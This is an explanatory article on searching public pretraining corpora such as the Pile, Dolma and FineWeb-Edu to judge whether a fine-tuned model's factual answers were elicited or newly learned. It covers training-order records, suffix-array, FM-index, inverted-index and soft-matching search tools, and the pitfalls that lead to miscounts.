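# Searching released pretraining corpora to check what a language model could already know

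## What a corpus search can tell you about a fine-tuned model

Developers first pretrain a large language model by adjusting it to predict each next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a very large body of text, the pretraining corpus. This produces a base model, which they later fine-tune on a much smaller set of examples, such as questions with their answers. If a model can name Dante's birthplace only after fine-tuning, it may have learned the fact from the fine-tuning examples, or it may have learned the fact during pretraining and fine-tuning made it easier to retrieve. For a few families of models, including Pythia and OLMo, the developers have published the pretraining corpus, so researchers can search it for the fact, count the passages that state it, and compare the counts with the model's answers before and after fine-tuning.

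*Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang et al., 2026) describes a case where such a search would be useful. The seven-billion-parameter model OLMo-2-7B was tested on Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries. It had to answer with no reference text in the prompt and without writing out any reasoning, and it got 22.79 percent right. After reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to a separate set of questions, its score on the test rose to 36.91 percent. The model was not a base model even before this training, because it had already been fine-tuned once to follow instructions, but the puzzle is still how more training enabled it to answer many questions it had failed before.

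### Elicitation and new learning

Such a gain may come from elicitation, in which fine-tuning brings out what the base model already knew, or from new learning, in which the knowledge comes from the fine-tuning data. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) call these eliciting and teaching in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. They say the difference matters in practice because someone with little data and computing power may be able to elicit an ability the model already has. Teaching a missing ability takes more of both, and the amount needed is easier to predict.

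In the OLMo case, the experiment's design favours elicitation, because Yang and colleagues removed every test question they found that asked for the same fact as a training question. The training method alone would not have shown whether the capability was elicited or created. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that imitating good enough demonstrations can teach a model behaviour it would not have produced by itself, while reinforcement learning may only amplify what the base model could already do. A single run can also both elicit and create capabilities. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026), a model fine-tuned on some terms from an ontology also went from wrong to right on 22 of 379 terms excluded from the training, and it had shown weak traces of knowing most of those 22 beforehand.

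Some of the gain from fine-tuning may come from learning the format of the task rather than new facts. A base model continues text, so it may follow a question about Dante with another question about Dante, and fine-tuning teaches it to give a short answer instead. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) separates the two effects by training on a mixture of facts the model knows well and facts it doesn't know. Improvement on the known facts measures adaptation to the format, while improvement on the unknown facts measures new learning.

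That design needs a way to tell beforehand what the model knows, and the obvious way is to ask it questions. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026) relies on this check. Six base models answered 1,000 questions from each of two datasets and scored between 3.8 and 6.0 percent. The paper infers that the models did not know the facts that fine-tuning was about to add. This may well be right, since scores did not rise with model size, and one would expect them to if the facts had been common in pretraining. But several experiments show that a wrong answer is weak evidence that a model does not know a fact.

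Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question from their models before reinforcement learning. On questions where none of the 128 was correct, the trained models still got 6 to 13 percent right. Some of those answers could be better guesses rather than recovered facts, and the sampling can't rule that out. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier on other facts to predict from the model's internal states whether a proposed answer was correct. For 9 percent of their questions, the classifier scored the true answer above every wrong candidate, although the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts.

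Large models show this gap too. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could supply a fact when given the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it, and whether it could answer ordinary questions about the same fact. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro passed the easier first test on 95 to 98 percent of facts, but without intermediate reasoning they could not reliably answer questions about 25 to 33 percent of facts. A base model that encodes a fact but can't reliably recall it can therefore have the same score before fine-tuning as one that lacks the fact.

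One way round this is to measure how much information the training puts in. Donoway and colleagues go through the *n* training examples in order and record, for each, the loss: the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label just before training on it. From the sum they subtract what the same number of fresh examples would cost the finished model:

EDL = Σᵢ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L_test(θ*)

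Here ℓ is the loss on example *i*, θᵢ₋₁ is the model before that example, and L_test(θ*) is the finished model's average loss on test data. The difference, excess description length, estimates how much generally useful information the model absorbed. *Bits That Count* found that when a model already had an ability, a few bits from a single example were often enough to bring out a large part of its best performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* similarly found that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, recovered up to half of the performance gap. These methods need no pretraining corpus, but they describe a whole task and training run and cannot trace one answer about Dante to its source.

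### The weak-to-strong problem

The distinction matters a great deal in weak-to-strong experiments, in which a strong model learns from the labels of a weaker one. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced them at OpenAI as a stand-in for a future problem, that of people supervising systems more capable than themselves. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, errors included, and fine-tuned a large model on those labels. For comparison they also trained the large model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling. Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

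PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60 percent, the ceiling is 80 percent and the student reaches 70 percent, the measure is 50 percent. GPT-4 typically achieved about that on language tasks with a GPT-2-level supervisor, and a modified training objective raised the measure to nearly 80 percent. Burns and colleagues expected something like this because the weak labels only have to elicit what the strong model "already knows", not teach it the task.

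A fine-tuned model may already know how to do a task because its pretraining corpus contains examples of people doing it well. Burns and colleagues call this pretraining leakage. They think it highly likely that GPT-4's pretraining data included simple science questions like those in SciQ, one of their benchmarks, at least in some implicit form. Future systems may have abilities that no person ever demonstrated in writing, and those could be harder to bring out, so their results may be too optimistic. As a check, they used AlexNet, an older image classifier, to supervise vision models pretrained without labels. Those models still clearly outperformed AlexNet, so a model can outperform its supervisor without leakage. It remains unclear how much leakage adds in the language experiments, and outsiders cannot search GPT-4's corpus to measure it.

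They can get closer with public models. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through training. The task was to predict which responses people would judge more helpful or less harmful. The student failed to surpass its supervisor over roughly the first 15 Pythia checkpoints, but succeeded at later ones. This is good evidence that the effect depends on pretraining but poor evidence about leakage, because a model that early in training still lacks nearly everything it will learn, including a general command of language. On the schedule that Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) describe in *Pythia*, 15 checkpoints cover only about 8 billion of the run's 300 billion tokens. Showing that particular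 passages made the difference would require finding them in the training data.

### From a question to a count

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2023) uses the example question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", with the accepted answers "Florence", "City of Florence" and "Italy". Researchers ask the model such a question closed-book and often score the reply by exact match, which checks whether its text is identical to an accepted answer. This is easy to run but a little imprecise. With this list, it accepts "Italy", which is not a city, and rejects "Firenze", the Italian name for Florence. Strict versions also reject a full sentence that contains the right word, so a model that has only learned to answer briefly can appear to have learned facts.

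The simplest corpus search looks for an n-gram, a run of *n* consecutive words or tokens. "Dante was born in Florence" is a 5-gram, counting by words. Searching for it finds only that wording, so it misses "Florence, where Dante was born". Kandpal and colleagues instead search by co-occurrence, counting the documents that mention both Dante and Florence, in any order and at any distance. Other researchers count fixed-length chunks of text instead of documents. Co-occurrence finds the reworded sentence, but it also finds an account of Dante's exile from Florence that never mentions his birth. A document that gives his birthplace is called answer-bearing, and a question is called supported if the search results include at least one such document.

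One fact may have three relevant documents in the corpus and another 100,000, so researchers usually group questions into logarithmic bins (1 to 10 documents, 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000 and so on) and calculate the share of correct answers in each. Plots of these shares led to the field's best-known result, that models answer poorly when the corpus has few relevant documents.

### Four questions behind one search

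A hit for Dante and Florence doesn't prove that the model already knew the answer. There are four separate questions: whether the corpus states the fact, whether this model's training included that part of the corpus, whether the model stored the fact, and whether it can produce the fact when asked.

A search can show only whether the corpus states a fact, and a match is stronger evidence than an empty result. One sentence giving Dante's birthplace is enough to establish that the corpus states it. An empty result may mean that the fact is missing, or that the text calls him a native of "the city on the Arno" instead of naming Florence.

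Training records can show whether a model was trained on the Dante sentence. The standard Pythia models trained on about 300 billion tokens from the Pile, which contains 334 billion tokens under the same tokenizer, so roughly a tenth of the text may never have been used. Biderman and colleagues therefore published the training order, with a tool that lists the contents of every batch. A researcher can use it to check whether the sentence appeared and at which step, then compare the checkpoints from before and after that step.

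To find out whether a model has stored a fact, a researcher has to test the model. One way is the completion test of Calderon and colleagues, who had to assume that Wikipedia was in the training data of the closed models they tested. With a public corpus, a researcher can take the passage from the training text itself, cut it off just before "Florence", and see how the model completes it. Even a correct completion can have more than one explanation. *NanoKnow* (Gu, Jedidi and Lin, 2026) points out that closed-book answers show what a model knows but not how it came to know it, since it may be combining other facts. A model that has seen Dante called a Florentine poet could infer "Florence" from that.

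A model can store facts and still fail to produce almost all of them when asked. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people, wrote a six-sentence biography of each, and pretrained small models only on these biographies. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about half the people ("What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?") and tested them on the other half, so correct answers had to draw on the biographies, apart from lucky guesses. When each person had a single biography, the model could recite the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7 percent of the questions correctly. With five versions of each biography, differently worded and with the sentences shuffled, it answered 96.6 percent correctly. A search would have found the birth cities in both corpora. More exposure to the same wording didn't help either. A larger model trained on every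 single-version biography 1,350 times still could not answer questions about the people in the test.

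## Choosing a model whose training text is known

Researchers need only a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, to compare its scores before and after fine-tuning, as Yang and colleagues did with OLMo-2-7B. To find out where its answers came from, they also need its training text, which most developers don't publish. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) graded what developers disclosed about pretraining in 41 model releases. For 27 of these, the developers had published the weights but not everything needed to reproduce the model. They gave the size of the corpus for 23 of the 27, but never enough information for an outsider to reproduce the data. The developers of the other 14, the open-source group, all gave enough information to reproduce it.

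An open-source label does not always mean that all of a model's training text can be searched, either. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) introduces Soofi S, which its developers trained mostly on public datasets but partly on Genios, a commercially licensed corpus. The model still meets the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI, which allows training data that developers document but cannot share. A search of the public part might find Dante's birthplace, but if it doesn't, the model could still have learned it from Genios.

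Heineman (2026), in *A tour of data, eval, and scaling language models with Olmo*, gives a stricter list from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which develops OLMo: weights, intermediate checkpoints, detailed recipes, all the data, code and documentation. For a corpus search, "all the data" has to mean the following:

- the text in the version the model read, after filtering and deduplication (the removal of repeated text)
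- the mixture, meaning how much text the developers took from each source and how often they repeated it
- the order in which the model read the text
- the data for every later stage of training, including fine-tuning.

### Models with public training text

EleutherAI, a research group, built Pythia for such studies. It trained each of eight model sizes twice, once on the Pile and once on a deduplicated copy. BLOOM is larger but a weak choice for questions in English. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) reports that only 30 percent of BLOOM's multilingual corpus, ROOTS, is English. The paper's own corpus, also called Dolma, is in English and combines web pages, code, scientific papers, books, Reddit posts and Wikipedia. Ai2 used it for the first OLMo models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes the second generation, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch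 and colleagues, 2025) describes the third.

Two other model families are much smaller. nanochat, with code by Andrej Karpathy, is a set of chat models that were originally trained on FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) trained 12 models on English Wikipedia alone and labelled the people, places and other entities in the text.

| Models | Pretraining corpus, in tokens | Model sizes, in parameters | Checkpoints | Training order | Access to the text |
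|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | The Pile: 334 billion, or 207 billion deduplicated | 70 million to 12 billion | 154 per model | Public, batch by batch | Download; in use in October 2026 |
| BLOOM | ROOTS: about 400 billion | 560 million to 176 billion | As few as 8 per model | Unclear | Listed as released in 2024 |
| OLMo | Dolma: about 3.1 trillion (version 1.6) | 1 and 7 billion | More than 300 for the 7B model | Public, batch by batch | Download |
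| OLMo 2 | OLMo-mix-1124: 3.9 trillion, then samples of Dolmino Mix 1124 | 1 to 32 billion | Thousands in total | Public for pretraining | Download; in use in 2026 |
| OLMo 3 | Dolma 3 Mix: 5.93 trillion; Dolmino: 100 billion; Longmino: 50 or 100 billion; then the Dolci post-training sets | 7 and 32 billion | All intermediate checkpoints | Code public; released mix is a reconstruction | Download |
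| nanochat | FineWeb-Edu sample: about 100 billion | 561 million to 2.2 billion | Mostly finished models | Fixed shuffle in numbered files | Download |
| LMEnt | English Wikipedia: 3.6 billion | 170 million to 1 billion | About 4,000 in total | Public, chunk by chunk | Download |

The token counts are only roughly comparable because each depends on the tokenizer. Soldaini and colleagues, for example, give 387 billion for the Pile. Recent use is the best sign that a corpus is still available. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) trained small models on EleutherAI's copy of the Pile, already shuffled into Pythia's training order.

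Developers released other fully open models in 2026. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that uses 2.8 billion of its 16 billion parameters for each token. The release includes checkpoints from every major training stage, the data mixtures and the training code. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes two models that handle images and text, released with open data, training code and a separate checkpoint for each post-training stage. Neither release list includes the training order, so researchers who need it would have to check whether they can rebuild it from the code.

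### Text in the corpus and text the model read

Even with a full release, a researcher can search the wrong text. Developers usually gather a large pool of documents and then sample a training mix from it. For OLMo 3, Ai2 published both the pool, which has 9.31 trillion tokens, and the mix, which has 5.93 trillion. The pool contains 6.67 million documents from Wikipedia and Wikibooks, but the mix contains only 4.24 million. A search of the pool could find Dante's birthplace in an article that was not in the pretraining mix.

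Searching the pool can also undercount how often a text appeared in training. Ettinger and colleagues repeated the best web pages up to seven times in the mix, so a document that appears once in the pool may have been used seven times. The released mix is a reconstruction of what they sampled during training, though they say it includes every token used. The 7B model trained on the whole mix once, while the 32B model stopped after 5.5 trillion tokens, leaving about 7 percent of the mix unused.

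The larger OLMo 2 models trained on some of their pretraining text more than once. The 7B model made one pass over the 3.9-trillion-token mix, but the 13B model trained on 5 trillion tokens and the 32B model on 6.06 trillion, or about 1.3 and 1.6 passes. The 32B model may therefore have trained twice on a document that appears only once in the mix. The deduplicated Pythia models also made about one and a half passes over their smaller corpus, while the standard Pythia models didn't finish one pass over the original.

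The choice of version can change a count by more than this. Before deduplication, OLMo 3's web data held 38.7 billion documents. Ettinger and colleagues removed exact copies, which left 12.8 billion, and then near-copies and repeated passages, which left 9.7 billion. If many sites had copied the same short biography of Dante, a count on the version before deduplication could be several times too high. Ettinger and colleagues also removed text that matched benchmark questions from the data for a later training stage, including more than 60,000 examples from DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark. Many of these came from Flan, a public collection of instructions with answers, so a search of the original Flan would find questions that had been removed from OLMo 3's copy.

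That later stage is midtraining, a shorter run on selected text after the main pretraining. It is easy to overlook because developers often publish its data separately and still call the resulting model a base model. OLMo 3's midtraining mix included 3 billion tokens of reading-comprehension questions and answers that another language model had written from Wikipedia passages, and 5.9 billion tokens of multiple-choice questions written from Reddit posts. So an OLMo 3 base model has already been trained on question answering, and that training may have included a fact that the main corpus lacks.

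Models fine-tuned to follow instructions have been trained on still more text. Yang and colleagues began their reinforcement learning with an OLMo 2 model that had already gone through pretraining, midtraining and instruction tuning, so a search of OLMo-mix-1124 alone could not show that an answer was absent from its earlier training text. The OLMo 3 RL-Zero models allow a simpler comparison because Ai2 trained them by reinforcement learning directly from the base model. Ettinger and colleagues also removed overlaps between the reinforcement learning data and the earlier training text. However, the reinforcement learning covered mathematics, code, instruction following and general chat, so these models are better suited to studying skills than individual facts.

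### How much of FineWeb-Edu nanochat read

Gu and colleagues searched the full FineWeb-Edu sample for answers to their test questions. It has 97.2 million documents in 1,823 files, known as shards. The smallest nanochat model they tested, called d20, would normally have read only a small part of them. A copy of nanochat's training script from the cloud company Hyperstack includes the calculation:

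561 million parameters × 20 tokens per parameter ≈ 11.2 billion tokens

11.2 billion tokens × 4.8 characters per token ≈ 54 billion characters

54 billion characters ÷ 250 million characters per shard ≈ 216 shards

The script downloads 240 shards to be safe, but training requires only about 216, or 12 percent of the total. A training log that burtenshaw posted in *Pretraining Thread* is consistent with this. It records 21,400 steps, and its speed figures imply about 524,000 tokens per step, which again comes to 11.2 billion tokens.

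nanochat's data-preparation file, in a copy on Hugging Face, shows that the documents were in random order before the program divided them into shards. If a fact has *k* answer-bearing documents, the chance that d20 read at least one is therefore roughly

1 − (1 − 0.12)ᵏ

The chance that d20 was trained on at least one of a question's supporting documents is 12 percent if there is one such document, 47 percent if there are five and 92 percent if there are 20. Each question in Gu and colleagues' rarest group of supported questions has one to five, so for any given question in that group, d20 was probably not trained on any of them.

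Researchers can correct for this using shard numbers, which Gu and colleagues include in each document's label. If training takes the shards in numerical order, d20 would have reached a document in shard 151 but not one in shard 900. At the same 20 tokens per parameter, the 1.9-billion-parameter d32 would need about 730 shards (40 percent) and the 2.2-billion-parameter d34 about 845 (46 percent). These are estimates because anyone training a model can change the ratio, and several of the checkpoints Gu and colleagues tested came from other users. Researchers would need each checkpoint's training log to get the exact figure.

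Gu and colleagues found that d20 was no more accurate on questions whose answers appeared more often in the corpus. They suggest that it was too small to memorize the facts. Unread shards may have contributed, but they can't be the main reason, because d20 models got less than 3 percent right on Natural Questions even with the relevant passage in the prompt.

A model called nanochat wasn't necessarily trained on FineWeb-Edu. According to a copy of the project's README on GitHub, the standard training recipe switched to another corpus, NVIDIA's ClimbMix, on March 4, 2026. *nanochat-d26 chat model (973M, SFT)*, by jkminder, describes a model in the newer style, trained on 7.35 billion tokens of ClimbMix. The original recipe also had later stages, whose data a search of FineWeb-Edu would miss. Simon Willison lists 568,000 midtraining examples of conversations, exam questions and school mathematics,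 and another 21,400 examples for fine-tuning.

### Counting up to a checkpoint

With the training order, researchers can count what a model had read by a particular point instead of counting over the whole corpus. A model trains in steps. At each step it reads one batch, which consists of many fixed-length sequences of tokens. For two terms *a* and *b*, the count at step *t* is

Cₜ(a, b) = number of sequences in batches 1 to *t* that contain both *a* and *b*

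A researcher can rebuild the training batches in order and count the sequences up to a checkpoint's step that mention both Dante and Florence. The researcher then asks that checkpoint where Dante was born. Repeating this at several checkpoints shows whether the answer improves as the count grows.

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) wrote a program called BatchSearch for *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*. They used it to count about 10,000 terms in the roughly 2 trillion tokens of Dolma that OLMo was trained on, which took 900 processors about a day. They counted within training sequences rather than whole documents because training often splits a long document. If Dante appears on its first page and Florence on its last, the two names may never appear together in a training sequence. Counts over whole documents were slightly higher, but close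 enough to use when the training batches are unavailable. They had to use whole-document counts for GPT-J, an older model trained on the Pile.

Researchers counted how often pairs of terms had appeared together at different points in OLMo-7B's training, to study how the model encodes relations such as a country and its capital. In some cases, a simple linear formula can turn the model's internal state for "France" into its state for "Paris". Such a formula worked consistently once the paired terms in a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times on average, whether early or late in training. A single count for the finished corpus could not have shown that the timing made no difference.

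In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) adapted BatchSearch to OLMo 2. They calculated a running total for every saved checkpoint and counted variants of a name, such as "U.S.A." and "United States", together. This kind of count is simpler with LMEnt, because each chunk of text is numbered by its place in the dataset and the data loader, the program that feeds text to the model, shows which batch contained it. In LMEnt, Gottesman and colleagues reshuffled the chunks for each pass through the dataset, so each chunk appears at a different step in each pass.

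The more often developers saved a model during training, the more precisely researchers can tie a count to a change in the model. After the first few hundred steps, Pythia has a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, during which the model reads about a million sequences, or 2.1 billion tokens. If a Pythia model learns Dante's birthplace between two checkpoints, a sentence about Dante in that interval is a plausible cause, but so is other text the model read then. LMEnt also has a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, but its batches are smaller, so each interval covers only about 33 million tokens.

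Step-by-step counts are harder to interpret after pretraining. Walsh and colleagues ran midtraining for OLMo 2 7B three times, with the data in different random orders, and averaged the weights of the resulting models. They averaged four runs for the 13B and 32B models, and Ettinger and colleagues merged two runs for OLMo 3 32B. Researchers can still calculate a total for each run, but the final model does not come from a single ordering of the data.

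### Small transparent models and larger ones

LMEnt has the most complete records, but its models answer few factual questions correctly. Their best overall score was 7.4 percent on PopQA, a set of questions about entities that range from famous to obscure. Pythia-1.4B scored 8.7 percent and OLMo-2-1B 13.9 percent. On questions whose subject and answer often appear together, the LMEnt score rose to 66 percent, about the same as Pythia's. This suggests that a small model can be a good stand-in for studying common facts. It is less useful for rare facts, where it is often hardest to tell elicitation from new learning. Ettinger and colleagues report 37.2 percent on PopQA for the instruction-tuned OLMo 2 32B, although the prompts may differ.

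A model's size can also determine whether an effect appears. Biderman and colleagues found that Pythia models were more accurate on tasks whose terms appeared more often in the corpus, but mainly in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, and only after 65,000 training steps. Someone who studied only the 1-billion-parameter model might have concluded that frequency made little difference.

Small models are still useful for experiments that would be too expensive at a larger scale. Chan and colleagues trained 163-million-parameter models to answer questions such as which of two countries is larger. Early in training, the models tended to pick the country they had read about more often. They then favoured the country in a particular position in the question, and some eventually learned the correct comparison. The researchers tested what caused these phases by changing the training data,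 and the phases changed as a result. However, the small models learned the task only when the researchers added artificial examples. OLMo 2 models of up to 32 billion parameters, trained without those examples, showed the same phases in the same order, though not every phase appeared for every task and size.

For tracing facts through fine-tuning, OLMo 2 7B is probably the best compromise among these models. It has learned far more facts than the LMEnt models, and it was trained on its main corpus for almost exactly one pass, so document counts are close to the number of training exposures. Researchers can also rebuild the order of its pretraining batches. They would still have to search the midtraining data separately. They could use LMEnt to check any conclusion that depends on when the model was trained on a particular passage.

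## Indexing and searching trillions of tokens

The simplest way to search a corpus is to read all of it for every query. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists DCLM-baseline, the web text collection that supplies about 95 percent of OLMo 2's pretraining mix, at 16.7 terabytes. The disks in the paper's tests read 1.2 gigabytes a second, so one pass would take almost four hours, and a study may have thousands of queries. Researchers build an index first, which can take days, but each query then takes seconds or less. The choice of index affects the results as well as the speed, because each kind misses some passages that another would find.

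### How a suffix array finds a phrase

Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, describe a search engine of the same name that counts phrases of any length. It relies on a suffix array, a sorted list of all the positions in a text. A suffix is the part of a text that runs from one position to the end. Their example, the string "aabaca", has six: "aabaca" (starting at position 0), "abaca" (1), "baca" (2), "aca" (3), "ca" (4) and "a" (5). Alphabetical order rearranges them like this:

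| Rank | Suffix | Starting position |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | a | 5 |
| 1 | aabaca | 0 |
| 2 | abaca | 1 |
| 3 | aca | 3 |
| 4 | baca | 2 |
| 5 | ca | 4 |

The suffix array is the last column: 5, 0, 1, 3, 2, 4.

Wherever a search term occurs in the text, a suffix begins with it. Sorting puts suffixes with the same beginning next to each other, so the four occurrences of "a" form one block, from rank 0 to rank 3, although they are scattered through the string. The program can count them from the two ends of the block alone. It finds each end by binary search, repeatedly comparing the term with the middle suffix in the remaining list and discarding the half that can't contain the end. Here the count is 3 − 0 + 1 = 4. Each entry in the block also gives the position of a match, so the program can go straight to the surrounding text.

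Each comparison halves the list, so a text of three trillion tokens takes about 42 steps for each end. For a query of length *L* and a text of length *N*, Liu and colleagues give the cost of counting with a suffix array as

O(L + log N)

Search time grows linearly with the length of the query but only logarithmically with the size of the corpus, so doubling the corpus adds about one step to each search. In practice, the query's length hardly matters, because fetching data from the disk takes much longer than comparing it. On RedPajama, a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, counting the occurrences of a two-token phrase took 20 milliseconds, and counting those of a 1,000-token passage took 19.

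The index takes up a lot of disk space. infini-gram stores each token as a two-byte number and each position in the suffix array as a five-byte number. For a corpus of three trillion tokens, that comes to

(2 + 5) bytes × 3 trillion = 21 terabytes

The RedPajama index took one machine with 128 processors about two days to build. The older method, a table of n-gram counts, would need 28 terabytes for RedPajama's 5-grams and couldn't be used to look up anything longer. A large corpus doesn't fit in a machine's memory during indexing, so Liu and colleagues divide it into parts, index each one and add up the counts. Researchers can also subtract the counts of one index from those of a larger index that includes it.

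Infini-gram counts occurrences, whereas Kandpal and colleagues counted documents. A biography that names Dante 50 times adds 50 to infini-gram's count. To count documents, a researcher has to look up which document each match belongs to and count each document once.

### Searching for two names together

Users of infini-gram can search for n-grams that occur near each other by joining them with AND, as in "Dante AND Florence". The engine gets the positions of each name from the suffix array and looks for places where the two are close together. Users can also add alternatives with OR. The engine groups OR before AND, so "Dante OR Alighieri AND Florence OR Firenze" finds either name of the poet near either name of the city.

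infini-gram's *API Endpoint*, the manual for the public service, describes two limits on these searches. The first is distance: by default the terms must be within 100 tokens of each other, and users can raise this only to 1,000. An article that names Dante in its title and Florence several pages later doesn't count, though it would in the method of Kandpal and colleagues. The two methods can therefore give quite different counts for the same corpus.

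Sampling is the more serious limit. If a term has more than 50,000 matches, the engine examines a random 50,000 of the documents that contain it and estimates the total from those. Suppose two names each appear in five million documents, and 3,000 documents mention them close together. If the engine samples each name independently, it keeps 1 percent of the documents for each, so each of the 3,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being in both samples. On average the engine would find 0.3 of them, and most likely none. The manual warns that this can happen with simple queries such as "birds AND oil".

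Each query response includes a field showing whether the count is approximate, which a researcher should check before accepting a count of zero. Raising the sample to 500,000, the most the service allows, would find about 30 of the 3,000 passages in this example, enough for a reasonable estimate. According to infini-gram's *Python Package*, neither setting has a fixed upper limit when researchers run the engine on their own computers.

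### A smaller index for exact strings

Xu and colleagues save space with an FM-index, a structure that biologists often use to search genetic sequences. It can count matches without the original text or the full suffix array. For each suffix in sorted order, it stores the character that precedes it in the text. In "aabaca", four suffixes start with "a". Three of them are preceded by "b", "c" and "a", and the fourth has nothing before it because it begins the string. To count "ba", the program takes the block of suffixes that start with "a" and counts those preceded by "b", which gives one. For longer queries, it repeats this step from the last character to the first, using a new block each time.

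The stored characters take up little space because common ones get short codes. Xu and colleagues also keep only every 32nd entry of the suffix array and calculate the others as needed. The whole index is 44 percent of the size of the corpus. Liu (2025) says in *Navigating the Ocean of Language Model Training Data* that this takes 12 times less storage than infini-gram, but the published figures for the Pile suggest a smaller saving. At 7 bytes for each of 383 billion tokens, infini-gram's index takes 2.7 terabytes, between four and five times the 0.59 terabytes that infini-gram mini takes.

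Searching the compressed index is slower. Counting a string of up to ten characters took less than 0.4 seconds, while a string of 1,000 characters took 25 seconds on DCLM-baseline. The public service is also more limited, since infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint* describes searches for one string at a time, with no AND operator. To find Dante and Florence together, a researcher would have to retrieve the text around every mention of Dante and look for Florence in it, which is feasible only for obscure names.

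### False zeros from tokens, capitals and spaces

infini-gram converts a query into tokens and finds only text that was divided into tokens in the same way. A search for "a" counts the word "a", not every letter "a" in the corpus. In the Llama 2 tokenizer, which most of the public indexes use, a word's first token usually includes the space before it. A search for "Dante" can therefore miss "Dante" after an opening bracket or quotation mark, where there is no space. A stray space at the end of the query can be worse, because it may become a separate token that hardly ever follows the name in the corpus.

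People who run the engine themselves have to convert their queries into tokens with the same tokenizer that built the index. Llama 2's tokenizer converts "natural language processing" to 5613, 4086, 9068. Another model's tokenizer would produce different numbers, which would match unrelated text in a Llama 2 index or nothing at all. It is easy to use the tokenizer of the model under study, such as OLMo 2, by mistake. The public service returns the tokens it searched for, so users can check how it divided the query.

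infini-gram mini avoids the problem with tokens because it searches the bytes of the text. But its searches are case-sensitive, so "Dante" won't find "DANTE" in a heading, and a line break between two words is enough to prevent a match. It also finds strings inside longer words: "dante" matches part of "comandante". A good test for either engine is to take a sentence that is certainly in the corpus and search for it first. If that returns zero, the fault is in the query.

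Even a correct query can miss most of the relevant text because of small differences in wording. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita et al., 2026) searched a 1.4-trillion-token version of FineWeb-Edu, nanochat's original corpus. "Olympics gold medalist" appeared 838 times, but an exact search for that phrase would have missed the 95,816 occurrences of "olympic gold medalist", without the *s*.

### Inverted indexes

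An inverted index lists the documents that contain each word, like the index of a book. If "Dante" appears in documents 4, 9 and 17 and "Florence" in documents 9, 17 and 30, then documents 9 and 17 contain both. The words can be any distance apart, so this is the most direct way to get the kind of count that Kandpal and colleagues used. But common words have very long lists, so searches slow down as the corpus grows.

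In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) used Elasticsearch, a widely used search engine of this type, for a set of tools called WIMBD. WIMBD can count the documents that contain a word, a phrase, or a combination of these joined by AND and OR. They applied it to ten corpora totaling more than 35 terabytes of text, including the Pile. Xu and colleagues estimate that the Elasticsearch index is about twice the size of the text. By default, Elasticsearch ignores capitalization and most punctuation, so it avoids some of the false zeros described above.

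WIMBD also has a separate counting program that goes through a whole corpus and can find duplicates. More than 60 percent of the documents in the Pile are duplicates, mostly because its creators deliberately repeated some sources. Ten documents about Dante may therefore be copies of just a few. The repeats still matter for a standard Pythia model, because it may have trained on each copy, but they aren't independent statements of the fact.

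Elasticsearch can also rank documents with BM25, a formula that scores documents higher when the query's words appear often, gives rare words more weight, and adjusts for document length. A researcher can enter "In what city was the poet Dante born?" and read the top results without guessing how the corpus words the answer. But BM25 ignores word order, and it finds a document that uses a synonym only if the document also shares other words with the query. The ranking helps researchers find passages to read, but they can't use the number of results to measure how many passages answer the question.

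### Soft matching

SoftMatcha 2 searches for a phrase and its close variants. It represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers, so that words used in similar ways have similar vectors. For the query "olympics gold medal", it first lists words similar to "olympics" and keeps those that occur in the corpus. It then extends each of these with words similar to "gold", keeps only the phrases that occur, and repeats this step for "medal". Without these checks, the number of candidate phrases would grow exponentially with the length of the query.

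When the query and a candidate have the same number of words, Yoneda and colleagues calculate the similarity as

similarity = 1 − log_β(Σᵢ(β^(1−cᵢ) − 1) + 1), with β = 10,000

Here *cᵢ* is the similarity of the two words in position *i*, and equals 1 for identical words. The least similar pair has by far the most influence on the result. "Gold" and "bronze" score 0.63, and "medal" and "medals" score 0.85, so "gold medal" and "bronze medals" score about 0.62. The program also allows extra or missing words, with a small penalty for words like "the" and a larger one for words that carry more information.

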